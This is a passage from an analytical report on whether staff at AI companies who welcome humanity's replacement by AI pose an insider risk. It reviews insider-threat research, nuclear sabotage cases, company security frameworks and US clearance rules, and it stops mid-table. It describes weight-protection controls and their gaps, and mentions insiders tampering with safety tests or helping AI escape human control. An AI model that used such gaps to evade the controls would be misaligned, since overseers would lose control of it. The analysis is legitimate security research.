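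Herbig attributes the rise since 1990 partly to a broader definition of espionage, which now includes leaks, export violations and the theft of trade secrets. The other causes Herbig gives are easier contact with foreign countries and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs.

Many of these people had more than one motive. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who passed American military secrets to China, mainly wanted money, but according to Herbig he also felt loyal to China and enjoyed the thrill of a double life.

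Even some terrorists have no obvious ideology. CNA's *The Challenge of Detecting Ideologically Unattached Terrorists* (2024) finds that 68 of the 320 offenders in its database, or 21%, had no clear ideological commitment. Some of them may have had beliefs that never became public.

All these samples depend on somebody noticing the offence and reporting it. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study*, which examined computer sabotage, lists too little damage, weak evidence and fear of bad publicity as reasons employers may not go to the police. The missing cases could be more ideological than the known ones, because people with a cause leave no payments to trace, or less ideological, because such people sometimes want publicity.

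A more basic problem is that the share of offenders who hold a belief is different from the risk that a believer will offend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of insiders at an organisation acted on a particular ideology and that no other insider held it. If 10% of all staff held the ideology, believers would be about twice as likely as their colleagues to become insiders. If only 1% of staff held it, they would be about 25 times as likely. The 20% figure is the same in both cases, and neither CPNI nor Herbig measured how common such beliefs were among staff who did nothing wrong.

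### The critical-path model

The best-known account of how an employee becomes dangerous gives belief a small part. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published by the CIA's journal in 2015, reviewed earlier studies and case histories and found that the same factors tended to build up in roughly the same order:

1. **Predisposition.** The person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a psychiatric disorder or a drinking problem, poor social skills, a record of breaking rules, or contacts with people hostile to the organisation.
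2. **Stress.** Something puts pressure on that vulnerability, perhaps a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The person starts to act in ways that colleagues can see, such as quarrelling, missing work, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
4. **Poor response by the organisation.** Managers ignore the behaviour, fail to investigate it properly, or react so harshly that they make things worse.

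A hostile act may follow, but most people never get that far, because the stress passes, a manager helps, or they have no wish to hurt anyone. Shaw and Sellers emphasize that only "a small minority" of people with the predispositions ever commit an insider act. They describe one company that sacked its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked into its systems, and he said afterwards that the security staff's rude and humiliating treatment had driven him to it.

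Belief is not on the list of predispositions, but the model covers it indirectly, through a person's contacts and travel. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba, had a father who campaigned for Puerto Rican independence, and she spent a year of college in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks, had links to hacking groups before joining the army. In both cases, an investigator following the model would have looked first at whom the person knew and then at what they believed.

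The model is harder to apply to a successionist at an AI company. Shaw and Sellers say that each organisation must decide which groups pose a risk to it. An intelligence agency can name its adversaries, but people from several AI companies have gone to Daniel Faggella's events, and attending was not disloyal. Contact with a group that wanted to free AI systems from company control would fit Shaw and Sellers' model much better, whatever that group thought about humanity's future.

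The evidence for the model is weaker than its numbers suggest. In one study that the paper cites, 92% of spies had suffered at least one bad event at work, such as a poor review or a personal conflict, before they handed over information. Many ordinary employees may have had similar experiences after a few years in a job, so without a comparison group, the figure can't show that trouble at work predicts espionage. The model also best fits people who are visibly struggling. The paper says that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but someone who acts on principle might be calm, sober and popular until the day they act.

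In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw later added "crime scripts", the steps insiders take to prepare and carry out an act. These may be more useful for catching a calm ideologue, because that person still has to get hold of the files. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk, which would help them spot such a person earlier.

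### Why most people with extreme opinions do nothing

Terrorism researchers have studied a similar question for longer. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko used to picture radicalisation as a single pyramid, with sympathisers at the bottom and terrorists at the top. They later replaced it with two, one for opinions and one for actions, because people often moved up one without moving up the other. They estimate that about 99% of people with radical opinions never take radical action. Some people join a violent group before they have adopted its ideas, because a friend or brother already belongs to it.

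Experts disagree about how much ideology matters even to those who do act. *Radicalisation and Preventative Measures* (Chapman, Hobbs and colleagues, 2018), a handbook on insider threats, cites work suggesting that ideology may play only a marginal role. It reports more agreement on the role of an identity crisis, in which a lonely or humiliated person adopts a group's identity as a kind of shield. Many young people who wanted to fight for Islamic State had recently lost a relative, and many followed friends or a charismatic figure into the movement.

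Practical checklists tend to mix beliefs with signs of ordinary unhappiness. A UK Home Office list of warning signs, which Chapman and colleagues reproduce, includes sympathy for extremist groups and advocating violence. It also includes signs of stress, drifting away from old friends, being quick to anger and refusing to listen to other points of view, though most workplaces have someone who fits the last two.

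The 99% figure doesn't apply directly to AI companies. In terrorism research, a radical opinion usually means approving of violence in the present. Most successionists approve of an outcome they expect long after their careers end, and many want it to happen peacefully, so the proportion who act might be lower than 1%. But a would-be terrorist has to find a weapon and a target, while an engineer with the right permissions already has access to both. That access could raise the proportion who act, although nobody has measured by how much.

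### Koeberg, Doel and Aum Shinrikyo

Ideological insiders have gained access to some very dangerous places. Camp and Williams, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point out that patterns are hard to find because so few nuclear insider cases are public. Individual cases can still show what colleagues could have noticed.

Rodney Wilkinson bombed the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town in December 1982, a few weeks before engineers were due to load its fuel. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, describe him as a former national fencing champion, a university dropout, a military deserter and an opponent of apartheid. While working at Koeberg as a labourer, he stole the site plans and took them to Zimbabwe, where he gave them to the African National Congress (ANC), then a banned liberation movement. ANC officers checked that the plans were real, vetted him,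 and asked him to carry out the attack himself, which he agreed to do after some hesitation.

Koeberg then hired him again, this time as a safety officer. He practised by smuggling in bottles of whisky and vodka. A guard caught him at least once and let him off with a warning. He later brought in four limpet mines in a hidden compartment of his car, carried them past a second checkpoint under his clothes, and set the fuses for a weekend, when few people would be there. The explosions did about $50 million of damage and delayed the plant by 18 months.

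The warning signs were clear. The plant apparently did no vetting, though Wilkinson's desertion alone might have kept him from getting the job. Managers had identified 16 December, a public holiday, as a likely date for an ANC attack, and his attack came within two days of that date. His opposition to apartheid would have been a poor predictor, because most South Africans shared it and almost none of them attacked a power station. His theft of the plans, his contact with the ANC and his smuggling set him apart from them.

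The same handbook includes a case in which political language was misleading. In 1979 David Dale, a temporary worker at a General Electric plant in North Carolina, stole two cans of uranium powder. He threatened to send samples to anti-nuclear groups and said this would turn the public against nuclear power. Dale, whose contract was about to end, wanted $100,000 and was not a campaigner himself.

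Ilyass Boughalab's employer had almost no sign that he would join a jihadist group. He inspected welds for a contractor at Belgium's Doel nuclear plant from 2009 to 2012, with clearance to enter sensitive areas of one reactor. He left for Syria in November 2012 and died there in 2014, fighting for a jihadist group. The contractor said it had been very pleased with his work, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharia4Belgium one of the accused worked on the Doel nuclear site*. NDTV's *Brussels Attacks Stoke Fears About Security of Belgian Nuclear Facilities* reports that his family said he became radical only after he received his clearance. A spokeswoman for the Belgian regulator said there had been no reason at the time to consider him a threat.

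Boughalab held violent beliefs but, as far as anyone knows, never harmed the Doel plant. He is often mentioned together with a real act of sabotage there that he did not commit. In 2014 somebody opened a valve and drained the lubricant from a turbine, which burned out. The plant closed for four months, at a cost of $100 million to $200 million. According to NDTV, the motive was still unknown two years later, and nobody has discovered what the saboteur believed.

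The plant also had an engineer who was open about his views. Worldcrunch, citing the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo*, reports that he had been in line for a senior post there, and that the operator dismissed him after he admitted to being a radicalised Muslim. His brother-in-law was a jihadist fighting in Syria. The report does not accuse him of doing anything to the plant, so nobody can say whether he would have attacked it if he had kept his job.

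Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, comes closest to what people fear from anti-humanist AI developers, because its beliefs concerned the end of most of humanity. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a war that would destroy civilisation and taught that killing people could benefit their souls. He recruited scientists, including a chemist from the University of Tsukuba who made the nerve agent sarin and a biologist from Kyoto University who tried and failed to make biological weapons. In March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

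These scientists are an imperfect parallel because they did not betray an employer. They worked in Aum's own laboratories on Asahara's orders, so they were more like the staff of an organisation whose leader has terrible aims than a lone engineer acting in secret. Besides the belief, they had explicit permission to kill, a commander, money and colleagues doing the same thing. Even in that setting, most members took no part. Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan, and prosecutors charged about 190 of them, or 2%, with crimes of any kind.

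Outsiders had plenty of warning about the group, and as at Koeberg, the strongest evidence came from things people had done. In 1989 a lawyer preparing a case against the group disappeared with his wife and baby son, and police found an Aum badge in their home. Members used sarin in Matsumoto nine months before the subway attack, and on 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces of sarin near one of Aum's compounds.

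### A worked example with assumed numbers

A hypothetical example with assumed numbers can help estimate how much an employer might gain by excluding everyone with such a view. An AI company has 2,000 staff, of whom 60 (3%) hold an anti-humanist view. The average chance that a staff member would commit serious sabotage if given the opportunity is 1 in 10,000, and people who hold the view are 20 times as likely to do so as colleagues who don't.

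Let *r* be the chance that someone without the view is dangerous. The chance for someone with it is then 20*r*, and the two groups together must give the overall rate:

0.03 × 20*r* + 0.97 × *r* = 1/10,000

The left side adds up to 1.57*r*, so *r* is 1 in 15,700. The chance for someone with the view is 20 times that, or 1 in 785.

Excluding all 60 would also leave most of the risk in place. People without the view contribute 0.97 of the 1.57, or about 62%, because there are so many more of them. And in about 12 out of 13 such companies, none of the 60 would be a saboteur, so managers would have excluded 60 harmless people.

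The multiple of 20 is a guess, and no study supports any particular figure. The table shows the results for different multiples, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| How much likelier holders are to be dangerous | Chance that a given holder is dangerous | Risk that remains if the company excludes every holder |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 20 times | 1 in 785 | 62% |
| 200 times | About 1 in 350 | 14% |
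| Only holders are dangerous | 1 in 300 | None |

If the multiple is 200 instead of 20, excluding everyone with the view would remove 86% of the company's risk. But a given person with the view would still be harmless in about 349 cases out of 350. Under these assumptions, the individual's risk can never go above 1 in 300, because even if every saboteur held the view, only 1 in 300 people with the view would be a saboteur. An employer could therefore be right that the group matters and still have almost no reason to suspect a particular member of it.

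The calculation also assumes that the company can tell who holds the view. If half of the 60 kept quiet about it and were as dangerous as the rest, excluding the other half would remove only 19% of the risk in the original example.

### When would a rare catastrophe justify attention?

One objection is that sabotage at an AI company might be so destructive that even a 1 in 785 chance is too high. For the same reason, most people would refuse to board a plane that had a 1 in 785 chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely.

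The objection has some force, particularly if people with different motives would do different amounts of damage. A thief who sells trade secrets costs the company money, while someone who wanted AI to escape human control might aim for irreversible harm. Suppose sabotage by a person with the view would be ten times as harmful as sabotage by anyone else. People with the view would then account for 86% of the expected harm (the chance of each act multiplied by the damage it would do), the same share as if they were 200 times as likely to act. A company with good evidence for such a difference would be foolish to ignore it, but so far there is no known case from which to estimate it.

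But large stakes also raise the expected harm from everyone else. If one act of sabotage would cost $50 billion, an employee with the view represents about $64 million of expected harm and an employee without it about $3 million. Both figures would justify spending a lot on safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve any change to a training run. If that rule halved everyone's risk, it would remove 50% of the total, compared with 38% for excluding all 60 holders, and nobody would lose a job over an opinion. Exclusion would remove more only if the multiple were much higher than 20, or if holders would do much more damage than other employees.

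A narrower belief could predict harm much better. Suppose that only three of the 60 think they would be entitled to act on their view without the company's permission, and that the other 57 are no more dangerous than anyone else. Each of those three would have about a 1 in 41 chance of doing harm. By paying attention to them, the company would address 36% of the total risk, almost as much as by excluding all 60. But about 40 in 41 such people would do no harm, so the company has reason to talk to them and check their access before considering anything harsher.

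They would also have the strongest reason to lie if an employer asked, but their friends and colleagues might know more. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on financial companies' computer systems. In 31% of cases, someone else, most often a co-worker, had specific information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

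## Do AI companies consider such views when they hire, vet and dismiss staff?

Michael Druggan lost his engineering job at xAI in 2025 and attributed this to his public posts about AI and human survival. This appears to be the only known case of a frontier AI company parting with someone who had expressed a view of this kind.

### Druggan and two other departures from xAI

Druggan may well be right about why he had to leave, but outsiders can't check his explanation against the company's records. Even if he lost his job because of the posts, xAI could have objected to them for different reasons. Managers might have thought that nobody who accepts human extinction should work on AI, or they might have objected only to an employee expressing that view where customers and journalists could read it. Only the first reason would make the view itself a security concern, and the company would then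 presumably also want to find employees who held it quietly. People from xAI attended Daniel Faggella's New York symposium in September 2025 and, as far as outsiders know, were not penalized for it.

Two other engineers left xAI after making statements unrelated to welcoming the replacement of humans by AI. Al-Sibai reports in *Poster's Paradise* that Benjamin De Kraker posted a ranking that put an unreleased xAI model below OpenAI's at writing code. He said the company told him to delete the post or lose his job. He called it a harmless personal opinion, refused and resigned. Because the model was unreleased, xAI had an ordinary commercial reason to object.

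The other engineer, Devin Kim, thought xAI was doing too little to protect people from its own model. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Kim sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) adds that, according to the lawsuit, his attempts to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok made him a target. He now runs an AI safety think tank.

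A dislike of staff who contradict or embarrass management would explain all three departures, while a rule against anti-humanist views would explain only Druggan's. This explanation is only a guess, because it rests on the accounts of three people who left unhappily, and Kim's allegations come from a lawsuit.

DeepMind, by contrast, hired Richard Sutton in 2017, two years after the talk in which he publicly questioned whether human extinction would be so bad. DeepMind may not have known about the talk, or may have seen it as academic speculation about a distant future. AI systems were much weaker in 2017, so a company might reasonably take the same remark more seriously now.

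### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Since September 2023, AI companies have published frameworks that describe how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and protect the models that have them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures to protect model weights in 11.

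The table covers five of the companies. It describes the security provisions that METR reproduced in December 2025, with some further details from Anthropic's policy. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

| Document | Date | Insiders | Access limits and monitoring | Background checks | Beliefs, values or motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 2025 | Includes "internal employees" among possible thieves, with a large exception | Access depends on job role; audits and tests by outside experts | None mentioned | Includes "hacktivists" among outside attackers; no motives given for employees |
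| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Not singled out | Access management, operational security and auditing | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 2025 | Covered indirectly, through RAND's security levels | Stricter levels for more capable models | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Not singled out | Only a core research team can reach high-risk models, and only a few experts can reach critical-risk ones | None mentioned | None mentioned |
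| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Not singled out | Security sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | None mentioned | None mentioned |

By including hacktivists (people who break into computers for a political cause), Anthropic recognised that an outsider might steal a model out of conviction, but it did not say the same about its own staff. xAI's term "motivated non-state actor" could cover an employee with any motive.

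Anthropic's standard for this level of security mentions employees, but in May 2025, shortly before first applying it to a model, the company excluded what it called sophisticated insiders. These are people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request it. The standard therefore excludes some of the engineers best placed to steal a model, though it still covers theft attempts by other staff, such as recruiters.

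Anthropic still had checks on those engineers. In a report on its security measures that month, it said two people must authorise access to the weights, so someone acting alone would have to deceive a colleague or find one who agreed with them. It also said it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours to copy at ten megabytes a second, but nearly four months at a hundred kilobytes a second. Such a limit gives the security team time to notice a theft, whatever the thief's motive.

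Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on the five levels in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. Level 2 is meant to stop skilled, opportunistic attackers. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders as well, and levels 4 and 5 deal with increasingly determined attacks by states. According to METR's excerpts, DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. On RAND's scale, the security recommended for a model that could help someone make a weapon is therefore not strong enough to stop a determined insider. DeepMind may do more than it recommends, and Google has far more experience of protecting secrets than most AI companies.

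Other companies mention insiders more directly. Microsoft says security for its high-risk models should protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can move between networks. Cohere, a Canadian company, restricts access to protect against "insider and external threats". Neither company's security provisions, as METR reproduces them, mention insiders' beliefs.

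These provisions mostly concern theft. METR groups them under measures to keep "unauthorized actors" away from model weights, and Amazon says it also protects its models' guardrails from unauthorised access. But a tester who runs an easy version of a safety test and an engineer who alters the training data both have authorised access. The provisions don't cover an employee who does a safety job badly.

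xAI has had to deal with tampering in practice. After the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025, the company said that employees would no longer be able to alter those instructions without review. It also promised to publish them and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. As far as the public knows, it did not propose to ask staff about their opinions, which would have been a roundabout way to stop people editing a file.

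Security engineers have a good reason to leave beliefs out of a framework. A rule that two people must approve a change works against a spy, a thief or a successionist, without anyone having to work out which one they are dealing with. But somebody must still run the computing clusters and approve exceptions to the rules, and a company that trusts fewer people with this work depends more on having chosen them well.

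The frameworks are also weak evidence of what the companies do. They are mostly about models, and a company would normally put its rules on vetting and discipline in internal personnel policies. It might also keep those rules secret, because an insider who knew which behaviour would trigger an investigation could avoid it. If Druggan's explanation is right, his employer acted on his posts even though its published framework doesn't mention doing so.

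### Would the hiring process bring out a successionist view?

When Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, left the company in August 2025, he wrote that he and Elon Musk had shared a vision of AI that benefits humanity, and "thus we recruited more like-minded engineers" as its first employees. In the same post, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), he said he decided to leave after a dinner with Max Tegmark, the physicist who had written about Larry Page's argument with Musk.

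Startups commonly hire like-minded people, and this might well keep out a candidate who told the founders that humanity should step aside. But that depends on the founders' opinions, which can change. Babuschkin recalled that Musk had warned of AI's dangers for years. Musk's "bootloader" post of October 2026 suggests that he may now accept a successor to humanity. If agreeing with Musk was the standard at xAI, an engineer with successionist views might meet it more easily now than in 2025.

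Mission statements are more stable, but also easier to agree with. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and that its main duty is to humanity. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind describes its aim similarly. Read plainly, these statements rule out human extinction. Someone who sincerely agreed with them, and took "humanity" to mean the people now alive and their children, would not be a successionist.

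But a candidate could mean something else by "humanity". The researcher at Faggella's symposium who thought the human spirit would live on in AIs could say without lying that their work was for humanity's long-term benefit, and so could a supporter of handover.

xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which does not mention people at all. When Musk launched the company in 2023, he argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity because people are more interesting than their absence. Sutton, who asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", might find that mission more congenial than OpenAI's.

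Companies also look for candidates who care about the mission, and successionists often care about it a great deal. Someone who believes that AI is the next stage of cosmic evolution would probably give a strong answer to the question "Why do you want to work on this?" To tell that candidate from one who hopes to cure cancer, an interviewer would have to ask what should happen to people once advanced AI exists. No frontier AI company has published an interview guide with such a question.

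Codes of conduct are no more likely to reveal the view. Google's public code covers subjects such as confidential information, conflicts of interest and how staff treat each other, and ends with an instruction not to be evil. An employee could follow every rule in it while welcoming human extinction. In most disputes over sensitive information, a company can also act on what someone did without asking what they believe. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for breaching its information rules. The researchers dispute that account.

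AI companies do investigate their own staff, but for reasons other than anti-humanist views. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that some have begun vetting employees to prevent the theft of intellectual property, though few details are public. It cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Silicon Valley companies were screening staff more closely because of Chinese espionage, and a 2024 *Business Insider* report that OpenAI was hiring someone to investigate its own employees.

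An investigator of this kind would normally start with something a person had done, such as downloading an unusual number of files. That could well catch a successionist preparing to leak a model, but it would not identify one who had done nothing. There is no public sign that either company wanted to identify such people. Vetting for espionage would also miss a successionist with no suspicious contacts or income.

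No frontier AI company appears to have said publicly whether holding a successionist view disqualifies someone from working there. The statements that Sam Altman, Alexandr Wang and Dario Amodei made against handover in November 2026 come closest, but the three were describing their own positions and announced no rule for employees. In its reply to the Axios report about its employees' opinions, Anthropic did not say what it thought of staff who disagreed with Amodei.

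A company might prefer to take no position on such views. If it declared them acceptable, critics would keep quoting the declaration. If it banned them, it would have to define them and decide whether the ban covered a researcher who expects to be replaced and dreads it, or one who hopes to upload their mind, and it might also have to explain how the ban applied to its founders.

### What outside advisers recommend

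RAND's 2024 report recommends reducing the number of people who can access a model's weights and setting up an insider-threat programme. Such a programme combines what a company's security, personnel and legal staff know, so that someone can connect, for example, an unusual login with a bitter dispute over a bonus. Like the critical-path model, this approach relies more on changes in behaviour than on opinions.

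RAND's later study, by Mitch and colleagues, has more to say about who should get the job in the first place. They studied security rules in seven American industries or programmes, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. Three of their proposals would have the US government help AI companies vet staff in sensitive roles:

- The government could give these employees a full background investigation and, if they pass, a security clearance. Officials would then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new problems. Only US citizens could take part.
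- It could carry out selected parts of that investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence agencies, without granting a clearance. The company would receive the findings and decide what to do about them. Foreign nationals might be eligible, but the government would need new legal powers.
- Companies could send in the names of people seeking sensitive jobs and get back a simple pass or fail, based on ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime.

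An American physicist might have no debts, convictions or foreign friends, and believe that a conscious AI should inherit the Earth. This physicist would pass the third check at once, because none of its categories fits. The second check would not reveal the belief either, unless the government chose to add questions about philosophy. Nor would the belief appear in the databases used for continuing checks, which record arrests, bankruptcies and suspected terrorists. If it came up in a clearance interview, the investigator's response would depend on the government's own rules.

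As an example of the pass-or-fail method, Mitch and colleagues describe a former US rule that required chemical plants to check staff against the government's list of known and suspected terrorists. The government found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access. The check could work because an agency had already investigated those people and listed them. Nobody keeps a list of people who would accept human extinction, and it is hard to see who could compile one fairly.

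Mitch and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to requiring clearances. AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad, and the requirement could shut many of them out. The agency that investigates applicants already has a large backlog. Databases contain old and incomplete records, so some innocent people would fail. Mitch and colleagues also warn that this kind of vetting concentrates on threats such as terrorism and espionage, and may miss insiders who are careless or want money. They do not discuss insiders who act for the sake of a future AI, but vetting may miss them for the same reason.

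They present this help with vetting as voluntary cooperation, which a company could decline and which they rate as less secure than any of the three regimes of common standards they describe. But some companies want closer ties with the government. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for faster security clearances for people in the AI industry, mainly so that officials could share intelligence with them. Employees who received clearances would also go through the government's checks.

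A different proposal, about personality, comes from *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a 2020 essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann. They worry about cruel or ruthless people gaining control of powerful technology. By malevolence they mean a combination of traits that psychologists study together: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They suggest research into tests that such people cannot fake, because anyone clever enough to be dangerous could work out the right answers to a questionnaire.

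If such a test existed, it might help choose the leaders of AI companies. It might identify a chief executive who planned to give a model a secret loyalty, or some of the selfish developers Andrew Critch described.

A test for sadism would be much worse at finding people who accept humanity's replacement by AI on moral grounds than at finding sadists. People can hold such views because they care about suffering, and can be gentle colleagues, so they would probably score low on the test.

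## Would a security clearance or government rule pick up such views?

Government vetting for a security clearance is far more thorough than any vetting an AI company has described, but a clearance is required only for access to classified information. The weights of a commercial AI model are not classified, so an engineer can have full access to them without a clearance. Engineers also cannot apply for one themselves, because a company's security officer starts the process when an employee has to work on a classified contract (ClearanceJobs, 2017). At a frontier AI company, those employees are mostly people who build products for the military and intelligence agencies. The manager in overall charge of a company with classified contracts usually needs a clearance too.

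### How the US government decides on a clearance

The applicant first fills in a questionnaire, for many years Standard Form 86, of more than 100 pages. It covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, arrests, drug use and any unauthorised access to computer systems in the last seven years. No question concerns AI or the future of humanity. Only the final section comes close to asking about ideas, with questions on whether the applicant has ever belonged to a terrorist organisation, or advocated terrorism or the overthrow of the US government by force.

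Investigators then check the answers against police, court and credit records. For higher levels of clearance, they also interview the applicant, neighbours, colleagues and former spouses. Since 2016 they have been allowed to read an applicant's public social media posts, though they may not ask for passwords. These posts are probably the most likely place to find a successionist view, if the applicant posted under their own name.

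An official called an adjudicator makes the decision, using Security Executive Agent Directive 4. This directive, ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and applies across the US government's executive branch. It has 13 guidelines:

- **Loyalty and foreign ties:** allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference.
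- **Private life:** sexual behaviour, finances, alcohol, drugs, and psychological conditions.
- **Conduct:** personal conduct, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of computers.

The adjudicator is supposed to consider the "whole person", weighing good information against bad and asking how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened and why. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Contractor employees can challenge a refusal under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992).

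The government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check official records and alert officials to anything new, such as an arrest.

### Three imagined applicants

Guideline A, on allegiance, is the obvious place to look for a rule about anti-humanist views. It states that "there is no positive test for allegiance" and lists warning signs instead. These include advocating "any act of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism, or sedition" against the United States, sympathizing with people who attempt such acts, and associating with groups that use force or other illegal means to overthrow the government or deny people their rights.

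Suppose three engineers at an AI company, Ruth, Owen and Dana, need clearances for the same contract. Ruth thinks AI will replace humans within a century and dreads it. Owen would welcome it and has published essays saying so. Dana tells friends she would help bring it about, even against her employer's orders.

Ruth should have no difficulty. She has made a forecast, and nothing in the guidelines concerns forecasts.

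Owen's case is less clear. The guidelines require applicants to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", which seems hard to reconcile with being content for every American to die out. But the warning signs in Guideline A are acts, or support for acts. It also mentions putting the interests of "another country" above those of the United States, but a civilisation of AIs is not a country. Henderson (2019), a former federal investigator who advises applicants, reads the guideline as covering "unlawful speech or involvement in unlawful action", and Owen's essays are lawful.

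An adjudicator alarmed by the essays might turn to Guideline E, on personal conduct, which includes adverse information that no other guideline covers but that suggests poor judgement. This would stretch the guideline, whose examples are things like dishonesty, disruptive behaviour and leaking an employer's secrets. The adjudicator would also have to explain how Owen differed from a Christian who looks forward to Christ's return and the end of all earthly governments. The directive forbids religious discrimination, and many people with that hope presumably hold clearances already.

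An adjudicator would probably refuse Dana a clearance under Guideline E, which covers "unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations", and would not need to decide whether humanity deserves to survive. Guideline A might also apply, although sabotaging a company is not necessarily sabotage against the United States. If Dana expected the AI to take power from elected governments, the adjudicator could reasonably conclude that she supported overthrowing a government by illegal means.

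So the guidelines draw roughly the right distinction, between holding a view and being willing to break rules because of it. But investigators would have difficulty finding out about Dana. She could truthfully answer no to every question about terrorism and overthrowing the government by force, particularly if she imagined a peaceful transition. A friend might tell an investigator about her plans, but only if the friend thought them worth mentioning. If an investigator asked her directly and she lied, she would normally lose the clearance, but only if someone discovered the lie.

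Refusing Dana a clearance would keep her off the classified contract, but she could go back to her old job. If that job included access to the weights of the company's next commercial model, the refusal would not protect them. The company would know she had been refused, but the government would not necessarily tell it why.

Britain's highest standard level of clearance, developed vetting, might be slightly better at finding people like Owen and Dana. It combines checks of criminal, financial and Security Service records with a long interview, and vetting officers speak to referees. The interview can cover family, relationships, money, drinking and general political views, though not which party the applicant supports. An interview that broad might well lead an applicant to mention what they hope AI will do.

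British policy also excludes people involved in actions intended to undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means", which covers more than force or illegal acts. On a very strict reading, it might cover someone working to have an AI govern in place of Parliament. It would not cover someone who only believes that machines would make worthy successors, because it applies to actions.

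### Two warnings from the Cold War

American officials have treated opinions as security risks before, and have had to disown some of those decisions. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Its charges included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb and his links with Communists before and during the war, most of which officials had known about for years.

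A review board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one. It said he had been entitled to his opinion about the bomb, and based its decision on his associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character, including lies he had told security officers. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying that the commission had broken its own rules and that the process had been unfair.

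His lies would still count against him under today's guidelines, and reasonably so. But AI researchers should be worried that a disagreement about weapons policy became part of a security case. If a researcher had annoyed officials by opposing a military project, a remark they once made that humans have no special claim on the future could appear in a similar list of charges.

The other warning concerns blanket bans. A 1950 law made it a crime to work in any defence facility while belonging to a Communist organisation that the government had ordered to register. Eugene Robel, a machinist and Communist Party member, had worked at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident, when prosecutors charged him in 1963. The government was not worried enough to stop him working there while he awaited trial. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled six to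 two that the ban violated the constitutional freedom of association.

The Court objected that the law covered all party members alike, including those who took no part in the party's activities, those who disagreed with its unlawful aims, and those whose jobs were not sensitive. A law banning successionists from AI companies would have all these faults. It would also be harder to justify, because the Communist Party had ties to a hostile foreign power, while successionists have no party, membership list or foreign sponsor.

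But the Court did not say that the government must ignore beliefs or associations altogether. It said that Congress could pass a narrower law to keep people who threatened sabotage out of sensitive jobs. The government also has more freedom over clearances than over criminal law. In 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since been very reluctant to question individual refusals. A successionist whom the government prosecuted for working at an AI company would therefore have a strong defence, but one who was turned down for a clearance might have little chance of reversing the decision. (Robel restricts what governments may do. Private employers are subject to employment law instead.)

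### What governments ask of AI companies

Most people who build frontier models need no clearance, so rules aimed at the companies could matter more. The table covers five such measures from 2025 and 2026, none of which mentions what employees believe.

| Measure | Legal force | What it does about insiders | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
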